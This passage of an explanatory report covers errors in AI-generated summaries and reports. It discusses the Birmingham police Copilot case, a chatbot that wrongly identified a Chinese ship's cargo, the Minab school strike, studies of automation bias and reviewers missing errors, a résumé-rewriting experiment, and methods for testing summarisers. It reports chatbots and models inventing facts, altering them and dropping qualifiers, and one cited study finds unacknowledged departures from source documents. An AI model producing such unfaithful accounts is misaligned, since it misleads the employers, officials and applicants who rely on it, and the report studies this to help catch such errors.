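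The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. People inside the force knew about Copilot by 6 January, but nobody had told him, and he believed the note on the subject that he had brought to the hearing. The MPs thought he should have asked for the evidence behind the note, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Guildford was in much the same position as a recruiter who reads a profile without opening the résumé. The answer in his note was clear but wrong, and the facts that would have corrected it were elsewhere in his own organisation. If the 24 October report had included the source of each statement, his staff could have answered the committee's question in December.

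The conduct investigation is still open. On 26 August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, who has left the post, along with three officers and a member of staff. It has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and found an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The senior officer, who led the compilation of the report, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it. The IOPC is investigating the other two officers for possible misconduct in their oversight and communications.

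These are allegations, and the IOPC stresses that its notices don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. The investigators are looking at both the person who ran the search and the people who were supposed to check its results.

### A chatbot and a ship's manifest

On 18 September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the report came about:

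1. Special Operations Command Pacific, a US military headquarters in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it.
3. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then went out to military officials.
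5. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look at the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and realised that it had the cargo wrong.

The operation ended there, and the ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Retellings of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got the intercepts. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst feeds it both the intercepts and the public information. In *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, the chatbot itself combines public information with intercepts held in government databases. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. An analyst who supplied everything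 could have checked the answer against the source file, but if the chatbot found the intercepts itself, the analyst may never have seen the messages behind the conclusion.

The kind of error is also uncertain. CNN's sources call it a hallucination, a term that covers both unsupported inferences and fabrications. The manifest might have listed a pump or a metal alloy that has both industrial and nuclear uses, and the chatbot might have stated the nuclear use as fact. A specialist could have corrected that inference by pointing out the other uses. If the manifest contained nothing of the sort, the chatbot fabricated the nuclear components, and anyone able to read the manifest could have seen that they weren't there.

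The second use of AI, to put the chatbot's answer into the standard format, made the mistake harder to notice. A chatbot's answer on a screen still looks like something to check, but the formatted version looked like the reports that military decision-makers are used to relying on, as Ynetnews notes. The West Ham match also became more credible when a search result became a sentence in a police report. In Birmingham, an officer's signature and the force's standing were enough to add that credibility without AI.

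### How firmly the ship story is established

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous people familiar with the incident, twice as many sources as the story about ICE recruits had. According to Israel National News, all four told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. It is unclear whether these were the same two people, or whether any of the four had learned of the incident from another.

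Other outlets' versions of the story leave out some of those limits. Ynetnews and The Indian Express attribute the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Israel National News quotes a single source as calling the report "entirely false" and saying that it "almost started a war", but The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the planned interception as a near "attack". These dropped qualifiers and altered facts, which are of the kind found in models' summaries, appeared in news articles within days of the original. Citations of the incident should use the weakest version that the sources support, which is that the US military moved to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that a chatbot had helped to produce.

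"Entirely false" also can't be literally right, since the ship existed and was in the Middle East. The false part was the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside the government can judge how wrong the chatbot was.

CNN could not identify the chatbot either. It might have been a commercial product or one made for the government. Engadget mentions several companies that recently agreed to supply the military, including SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Israel National News quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". If that is right, a government label would not have been a reason to trust the chatbot's answer more.

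Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions before publication. Later on 18 September, the Pentagon said publicly that it was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence and to using new technology responsibly to support accurate decisions, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). This statement of policy neither confirms nor refutes CNN's account, since it could be true whether or not an analyst ignored the policy that spring.

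The account is plausible, and it is specific enough for an official inquiry to confirm or disprove. The analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers and the original manifest would settle most of what remains unclear, if someone has kept them.

### Reports of similar errors in other agencies

One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the US intelligence community since the tools began to spread through the government. The claim came without examples, dates or numbers. The Maritime Executive attributes it to "sources", but Știrile ProTV and other outlets attribute it to a single source. It is a reason to look for further cases, but it can't support an estimate of how common they are.

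Some long-serving intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, told CNN they would expect such errors because the tools have put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. Several sources worried that younger analysts, who are used to the tools, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning, a form of automation bias. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The article also reports that agencies have no single standard for checking what the tools produce.

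These are impressions from people inside the system, and nobody has published data to test them. The remark about younger analysts deserves particular caution, because older colleagues tend to say such things about any new tool. Experienced people did no better in Birmingham, where the commanders who repeated the false claims about Amsterdam were senior officers, as was the chief constable.

### The school in Minab

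Early in the same war, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle News, puts the toll at about 175 to 180, most of them girls between 7 and 12.

The evidence reported so far suggests that AI was not to blame, though it quickly came under suspicion because the military was using it to help pick targets. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were responsible. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied without updating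 it to show the school.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He partly blamed the military's neglect of targeting as a profession during two decades of concentrating on counterterrorism.

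If these reports are right, the error was already in the database, not invented by a model. A faithful summary would have repeated it, and comparing the summary with the source file would not have revealed it. To catch an error in the source file, someone has to check how old the record is and whether newer evidence contradicts it.

AI may still have contributed by increasing the pace. Software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the campaign and enabled the US to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. A single person reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each:

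24 × 60 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4

This calculation indicates how many reviewers a campaign at that speed needs. It doesn't estimate how much time anyone spent, because many people share such work and can review some targets long before a war begins. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, has insisted that humans approved the strike, Particle News reports, but a person can approve a target without checking whether the record behind it is still accurate.

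### Where someone could have stopped each error

The three errors called for different checks, and the time available for them differed greatly.

| Error | Evidence that would have exposed it | Last moment at which a correction could help |
|---|---|---|
| West Ham match | A list of Maccabi's past matches | The SAG's reconsideration on 24 October |
| Ship's cargo | The manifest, read by someone who knew the goods | Just before the boarding |
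| School treated as a military site | Recent evidence of how the building was used | Just before the missile launch |

The first two errors were easiest to stop when the answer appeared on screen. The person who ran the Copilot search and the analyst who questioned the chatbot both knew that the text came from a machine, and the analyst also had intelligence about the manifest. Later readers had less information. When the ship report reached commanders, its format gave them no warning, and finding the error meant reopening the analyst's work while an operation was getting under way. Officials did find it, but it is unclear what made them look, and an organisation can't rely on someone becoming suspicious in time.

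The police had far more time, with thirteen days between the SAG's reconsideration and the match. The force did not withdraw or correct its report in that time, although a correction would have caused little more than embarrassment. A delay before the decision therefore helps only if somebody is responsible for checking the report during it. In Birmingham the obvious person was the intelligence commander, whom the force had not involved.

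Neither of those checks would have helped in Minab, where the false information was older than the operation. It could have been corrected during the years when the building was a school but the database still listed it as a military site. After that, the remaining chance was to check the target again before launch. Air Force Times reports that the people asking whether a human had verified the target were still waiting for an official explanation.

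## Why readers do not notice the errors

To catch a false claim, a reader has to find it odd or compare it with the source file. Generated summaries seldom look odd, and many people who use them never open the source file. In experiments, doctors and people screening résumés often accepted a machine's errors, while military cadets did so less often.

### Fluent errors and missing facts

A model produces invented and accurate claims in the same way, so both appear in the same confident prose. In the invented payroll summary, "Experienced with SAP payroll software" is no clumsier than the accurate claims around it. Yet people tend to look for poor quality. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 per cent of participants reported having met hallucinations, and more than half of those said they had recognised them by their poor content. Another 14 per cent were unsure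 whether they had ever been affected, which may be the most accurate answer because people cannot count the hallucinations they failed to recognise.

Readers also struggle to tell which texts came from a model. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked people to guess who had written research abstracts. In 33 guesses about abstracts written entirely by a model, participants chose "LLM-generated" 3 times, "human-written" 20 times and "LLM-edited human" 10 times. One participant credited a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher". Recognising a model's writing may not help much either, because readers who associate AI with error-free work have little reason to look for mistakes. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists named "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of summaries they suspected an AI had written.

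The mistakes are often small. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that most errors were unsupported inferences or subtle inaccuracies, such as wrong dates. The model Mistral scored longer summaries higher for usefulness but not for factual correctness. That result is about automated reviewers, though a human reader could easily mistake detail for accuracy.

Some errors make a text read better. Factal, a company that sells alerts to corporate security teams, gives an example in *Avoiding common pitfalls when using generative AI to write and summarize risk intelligence*. An AI summary of a news story about an arrest left out the words "police say" and so presented an allegation as fact. Only someone who has seen the original can tell that the shorter, clearer sentence is wrong.

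Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no sentence to doubt. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find omissions in notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and had a model score each note against the transcript. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. Across eight task setups, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing.

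People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But a recruiter who has only the summary cannot know that it omits the applicant's record of running payroll for 140 staff without a late payment.

### Checking means reading the source file

Checking a summary against its source takes the time that the summary was supposed to save. Suppose an applicant's résumé and interview transcript take 12 minutes to read and the summary takes one. For 1,000 applicants, a recruiter would need 200 hours to read the full files, or about 17 hours to read only the summaries. Reading every summary and checking it against the full file would take about 217 hours, longer than reading the files alone.

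Some recruiters do not check the AI's output. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. One of them put AI summaries of interviews into applicants' files for the hiring manager. The transcripts were available, but he said it was "very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 per cent of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because the bot did only what she told it to do.

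Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of these participants, so the interviews can show that such habits exist but not how common they are. The recruiters also reported only marginal efficiency gains. If that is typical, even modest checking could use up the time saved.

Readers of intelligence reports may be unable to check the claims even if they have the time. Agencies restrict access to intercepted messages and informants' identities because a leak could expose how they obtained the information. An official may therefore receive a conclusion without permission to see the evidence, and an engineer who could tell a nuclear component from an ordinary pump may never see the shipping manifest. These restrictions reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake.

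The standard report format also makes errors harder to notice. In the ship case, reformatting made a chatbot's answer look like finished intelligence. Factal warns that users of security software may similarly assume that somebody has validated a response because it appears in a professional tool. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in a CIA journal, Debora Pfaff (2026) of the National Intelligence University writes that reviewers now have to judge reports that mix an analyst's reasoning with a model's, and that analysts under time pressure may accept the model's part uncritically. Neither Factal nor Pfaff offers experimental evidence. The same problem can arise in hiring when a recruiter pastes a generated summary into a scorecard that bears the recruiter's name.

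### How correct answers build too much trust

People who check a machine's work and keep finding it correct tend to check less. This is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. In a 2016 review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

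Readers can become worse at catching errors when a model improves. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors and readers miss half of them, while a new one makes 20 and readers miss 80 per cent. Missed errors fall from 50 to 16, so the new model is still an improvement. But a manager who assumed that readers still caught half would expect only 10 missed errors.

An experiment with radiologists shows how strong the bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even the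 most experienced dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

All of the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the trust those suggestions built from a general readiness to follow software. The suggestions were also ratings rather than prose. According to the review, fluent language may make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

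### Following and resisting a machine's advice

In hiring, people can follow an AI's biased recommendations even with the résumés in front of them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard rounds in which a participant wasn't paying attention. A simulated AI recommended some of the applicants, and the researchers controlled how strongly it favoured one race.

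Without AI recommendations, participants chose more white than non-white applicants for high-status jobs 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 90.4 per cent when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9.3 per cent when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations, but when the bias was total, they went against it in roughly 9 to 15 per cent of cases.

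Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. Those who saw it recommend only non-white applicants for high-status jobs were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white applicants than without AI. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

These results are stronger evidence that the AI influenced participants than that participants missed its errors. Because the four qualified applicants were so similar, following the AI didn't lower the quality of the shortlist, and a participant short of time could reasonably have used it to break a tie. The participants were also paid online volunteers, not recruiters at work. Even so, they had the résumés on the same screen, while many people who read summaries don't have the source documents in front of them.

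*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched CVs by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. The study measured fairness, so it doesn't show whether these recruiters would also catch false claims.

Kahn and colleagues found more resistance in a military task. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

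On the easier images, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which its advice was right. The comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

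Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as excessive distrust of the AI. That figure is probably too high. It seems to count everyone who received correct advice and did not switch, including those whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The cadets' total of 516 trials points that way, because it is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice:

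236 cadets × 5 easier images × 0.44 with AI advice ≈ 519

Distrust can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but the experiment can't establish that, because the groups differed in other ways and took part three years apart. The cadets took the adviser's stated reliability into account, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way.

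The task also made it easier to resist the AI's advice than it would be for someone reading a summary. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they could check the advice against the image. An analyst who starts with a chatbot's conclusion has no earlier judgement to compare it with.

### How often people catch errors in generated text

Several studies have directly tested whether people correct a model's writing, most of them in medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

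Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, the trade magazine Medical Economics reports. Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Those figures suggest that some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. If 45 per cent of the doctors sent a given draft unedited, that is nine people, fewer than the 13 or more who didn't fix the error. A record that someone edited a summary is therefore poor evidence that they checked its facts.

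Doctors did better in an emergency department study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented item, a description of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in, but one case is too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors. The audit also found six omissions. These may not have been important, because doctors writing notes without the model left out the same items 58 per cent of the time.

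In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior doctors judged that summaries drafted by a model and then edited by people contained more invented material than those written by doctors, though the inventions were mostly not severe. The editors seem to have missed some of the model's errors. They had three minutes to edit and ten to consult the patient's record. The researchers acknowledge that these limits may have let more errors through, but many recruiters have even less time per applicant.

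### Takano's experiment with rewritten résumés

The most detailed test in hiring is by Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote ten synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements, with two advertisements for each résumé. Takano ran each of the 20 combinations three times under three conditions, which makes 180 runs:

- **Automated:** The model received an ordinary prompt, and nobody checked the result.
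- **Prompt rule:** The prompt also told the model not to add unsupported facts, upgrade qualifiers, reinterpret experience as belonging to another field or cover up gaps.
- **Human review:** The model received the ordinary prompt. The process then stopped at a human checkpoint, where Takano corrected the text.

Each résumé had a claim sheet that listed the claims in the résumé and some plausible claims that were not in it, such as certificates the person lacked. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from a different company, checked each rewritten résumé against the original and the claim sheet, and recorded every unsupported or altered claim.

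| Condition | Résumés with at least one error | Errors per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt rule | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Human review, before correction | 96.7% | 6.88 |
| Human review, after correction | 75.0% | 2.82 |

The review removed more than half of the errors, but it made only 14 of the 58 faulty résumés completely clean. It also introduced an error into one résumé that had none. How much the review removed depended on the type of error:

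| Type of error | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item the claim sheet listed as absent | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered fact | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

The original résumés had no names or contact details, so an invented name at the top of the page was easy to spot. A missing "basic" or an extra responsibility is much harder to notice. The perfect score for identities is also based on only six cases. A reviewer who catches 61 per cent of invented identities in the long run would still catch all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

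Takano worked under better conditions than most recruiters. The claim sheet listed the facts, a written protocol set the order in which to check them, and review sessions lasted no more than about two and a half hours. Nearly every résumé contained errors, so there was no long run of correct ones to encourage carelessness. Takano still missed nearly half of the dropped qualifiers. But a reviewer correcting seven errors in a résumé might overlook some that would stand out if they were the only ones.

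The difference between 50.0 and 75.0 per cent was not statistically significant, and the reviewer had to start from text that the model had written without the rule, so the results don't show that a prompt rule works better than a person. Takano also deliberately included in each advertisement a requirement that the applicant did not meet. Review reduced the share of rewritten résumés implying that the applicant met it from 47 per cent to about 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the prompt rule. Takano did not test the rule and the review together.

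Résumés for people with experience in two fields contained 7.92 errors on average without a prompt rule or review, compared with 6.12 for people with one specialty. The model changed roles or the scope of work most often for a person who combined German legal practice with localisation (adapting texts and products for other countries), turning legal experience into leadership of localisation programmes. Only four résumés combined two fields, so the pattern is tentative, but it is a reason to check career changers' summaries with particular care.

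A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did only slightly better. With the ordinary prompt, 18 of its 20 rewritten résumés (90 per cent) contained at least one error, and the average was 4.65 errors per résumé. It invented no identities, but that may be luck. The older model invented an identity in about 10 per cent of résumés, and at that rate a set of 20 would contain none about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

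The experiment has three important limits. Takano, the author, was the only reviewer, so the removal rates describe one person's work and can't show how well others would do. Rewriting a résumé to suit a job invites embellishment in a way that summarising it does not, so the 96.7 per cent figure is not an estimate for applicant summaries. Finally, a model counted the errors. Takano checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found that 18 were right. The other two concerned borderline embellishments, which belong to the largest categories of error. The experiment is best used as evidence of which errors a careful reviewer is likely to miss.

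### When a second report repeats the error

A second reader adds safety only if they do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues about doctors who work with language models. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 9 per cent of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they find the same errors difficult, up to 30 per cent can get past both, and the text will look well checked because two people approved it. Agreement between models can be equally uninformative, as when three of them rated almost every student agreeable.

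If two analysts ask the same chatbot about a ship, or one analyst relies on the other's report, the same false claim may appear in both reports. A commander who doesn't know where the claim came from may take the second report as confirmation of the first. Another model might make this worse when it summarises both. Factal has found that models can mistake an increase in news reports about a conflict for an escalation of the conflict.

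An error can spread from one document to the next in a single job application. Takano warns that a certificate invented in a rewritten résumé can become the basis for an interview question. The interviewer's notes might then mention the certificate too, and a manager would find it in two places. This risk is plausible, but Takano's published results cover only the rewritten résumés, not the interview questions that followed.

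### Errors in the rejected pile

Most faulty summaries concern people or reports that nobody looks at again. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the employer shortlists 100 of them, and 100 of the 1,000 summaries are faulty. If the faulty summaries are spread evenly, the shortlist contains 10 of them:

100 shortlisted × (100 faulty ÷ 1,000 applicants) = 10

The other 90 are in the rejected pile. If the employer reviews only the shortlist, then even a perfect reviewer never sees them.

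In this example, the shortlist has the same error rate as the full set of summaries, 10 per cent. In practice the rates may differ, because errors affect who is shortlisted. Suppose that 50 of the faulty summaries make the applicant look too strong and double the usual 10 per cent chance of being shortlisted, while the other 50 make the applicant look too weak and cut that chance to 2 per cent. The shortlist will then contain about 10 flattering errors and 1 unfavourable one. The reviewer might conclude that the model is too generous, because the other 49 applicants with unfairly poor summaries were rejected.

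Employers are unlikely to discover a mistake in an AI summary if it leads them to reject the applicant. If the summary invents a skill for someone who is shortlisted, the error may come out when that person has to demonstrate the skill at the interview or in the job. A rejected applicant usually doesn't see the summary, so can't point out the mistake, and the employer never learns how well that person would have worked. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she didn't have to double-check whom her AI filter had removed, because she trusted it. Her experience was unlikely to change her mind, since she met only the people it had let through.

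Discarded intelligence reports produce just as little feedback. If a summary leaves out the one important line in an intercepted message, the analyst may set the message aside, and no operation follows that could reveal the mistake. Someone might discover it only if the event the message pointed to happens and somebody searches the old files. A false alarm is more likely to attract attention because people prepare to act on it, as they did with the Chinese ship. If a chatbot had instead described real nuclear components as ordinary pump parts, the report might have gone no further, and nobody would have had a reason to check it.

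## Testing a system on your own documents before use

An employer that reviews only its shortlist won't find errors in the rejected applications. A test before launch can cover both groups, because the testers choose the files and no applicant's job depends on the result. It can also cover both the reports an analyst would act on and those the analyst would set aside. People record what each source file says, the system summarises the files, and the testers compare the two. Before the test, whoever is responsible for the process should write down what result would stop the launch, since it is hard to set a strict standard after seeing the results.

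### Choosing the source files

The main sample should be a random selection of files the organisation received over the past few months, including those of applicants it rejected and reports it ignored. Testers should then add a separate group of difficult files. The random sample measures how often errors occur in ordinary work, and the difficult files help testers find the causes. Testers should calculate an error rate for each group separately, because a combined rate would not describe either one.

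For an employer, the difficult files include badly scanned résumés and those showing foreign qualifications, career breaks or a change of field. In Takano's experiment, the résumés of people who had changed fields had more errors. Interview transcripts are also difficult, because a model has to keep track of who is speaking. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of dialogue, has a category for attributing words to the wrong speaker. In a summary of a job interview, that error could credit an applicant with the interviewer's experience.

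Intelligence agencies need test documents that include translated text and reports that contradict each other. *AraHalluEval* (2025) found that fabrication and inconsistency with the source were the most common errors in Arabic summaries across all the models tested. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that factual accuracy varied among 24 languages, broadly in line with how much material exists in each. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in Arabic. A linguist should also check any translation against the original, so that testers don't blame the summarising model for a translator's mistake.

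Some test files should contain surprising claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on documents whose claims either agreed or conflicted with general knowledge, and attributes unacknowledged departures from the document to alignment training, the stage that adjusts a model's behaviour towards what its developers want. An unexpected report may be the most valuable one an analyst receives, but if the model replaces its claims with more usual ones, the summary will still look sensible.

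Nobody should use the test files to improve the prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit particular files will do better on them than on new ones. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) kept the test files separate from work on the prompt when they tested a hospital's summarising tool.

### Writing the claim sheets

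For the invented freighter report, a claim sheet like Takano's might look like this:

| Claim | Source | What a correct summary does |
|---|---|---|
| The freighter unloaded 12 crates | Port agent, 5 May | Includes it |
| The crates possibly held pump parts | Port agent, 5 May | Includes it with "possibly" |
| The agent did not see the crates opened | Port agent, 5 May | Includes it |
| The owner's other ship called at a naval port | Shipping register | May include it, with the right ship |
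| The crates bore military markings | None | Leaves it out |
| The owner is supplying the navy | None | Leaves it out |

Two people should write the sheet separately and settle their differences before they see the summary. Otherwise, they may accept its choice of facts as the natural one. When two reports disagree, the sheet should list both versions with their dates and sources, so that a summary that gives only one version counts as having an omission.

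*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test against such a reference. The researchers compared an AI system's notes of simulated medication histories, item by item, with notes made by people. Of 2,160 items, the system recorded 36 wrongly and missed 10, an error rate of about 2 per cent. Nine of the 36 wrong entries were dates of birth, so a developer could start there. A reference can't list every claim a system might invent, so testers also have to check claims in the summary that the reference doesn't cover.

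### Splitting and scoring the summaries

The testers next divide each summary into claims. "Ran pay for 140 staff with no late payments" contains at least three: the person ran the payroll, it covered 140 staff, and no payment was late. They need a written rule for this, because how they divide the text affects the error rate. When six models extracted claims from articles for *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o found 22.4 per article on average and Gemma-27b found 14.0. Two errors would be 9 per cent of the claims by GPT-4o's count and 14 per cent by Gemma-27b's.

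Asking people whether a summary as a whole is faithful saves time, but they tend to approve summaries that are mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found this in *Averaging Bias*. They had five models judge each sentence of summaries from four public collections, then tested which rule better matched people's verdicts: failing a summary if any sentence is unsupported, or averaging the sentence judgements. Averaging matched better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

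Zhang and colleagues also checked sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had approved. Between 50 and 89 per cent of these sentences were unsupported, depending on the collection. The samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences each, but the results are reason enough to label every claim first and then use those labels to judge the summary.

Scoring takes two passes. Checking the summary against the source file exposes additions, alterations, dropped qualifiers and unsupported inferences. Checking the claim sheet against the summary exposes omissions. The testers should report each type of error separately. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) did this for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in summaries of 100 hospital visits.

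A single average can be misleading. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials on six dimensions from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The mean was 2.71 for selective reporting, 2.29 for factual accuracy and 1.55 for unsupported claims. Those three average 2.18, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the models kept adding unsupported claims.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the decision

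A wrong start date matters little unless it changes whether the applicant meets a job requirement, such as three years' experience. Testers can measure an error's effect by giving one decision-maker the faulty summary and another a corrected version, then comparing their decisions. With enough cases, this also shows whether the errors mostly help or harm applicants.

Where that takes too long, experts can rate the severity of each error. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, had doctors do this for seven products that write notes of medical consultations. They calculated both a linear and an exponential score from the ratings, and the choice between the two can change which product looks better. Suppose product A makes eight errors of severity 1 and product B makes two of severity 4. If the weights are 1 to 4, both score 8. If the weight doubles at each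 level (1, 2, 4, 8), A still scores 8 but B scores 16. An organisation should choose its weights before it sees the results and publish the unweighted error counts alongside the weighted scores.

Harm ratings should assume that nobody corrects the error. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors followed this rule when they rated the potential harm of errors from 0 to 5. The rule suits screening because many readers will never open the source file.

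### How many files are enough

Small error rates add up over a summary. If a summary has 20 claims and each is wrong with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy for software that makes an error in nearly one profile in five.

A test without errors doesn't prove that the system makes none. Suppose the testers check 300 independent claims and all are correct. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate p at which a clean result like this would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

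(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1 per cent

If a test finds no errors, a plausible upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked. For 300 correct claims, that limit is 1 per cent per claim. At 20 claims per summary, a 1 per cent error rate would still put errors in about 18 per cent of summaries, so 15 summaries without an error are much weaker evidence of reliability than the figure of 300 correct claims suggests.

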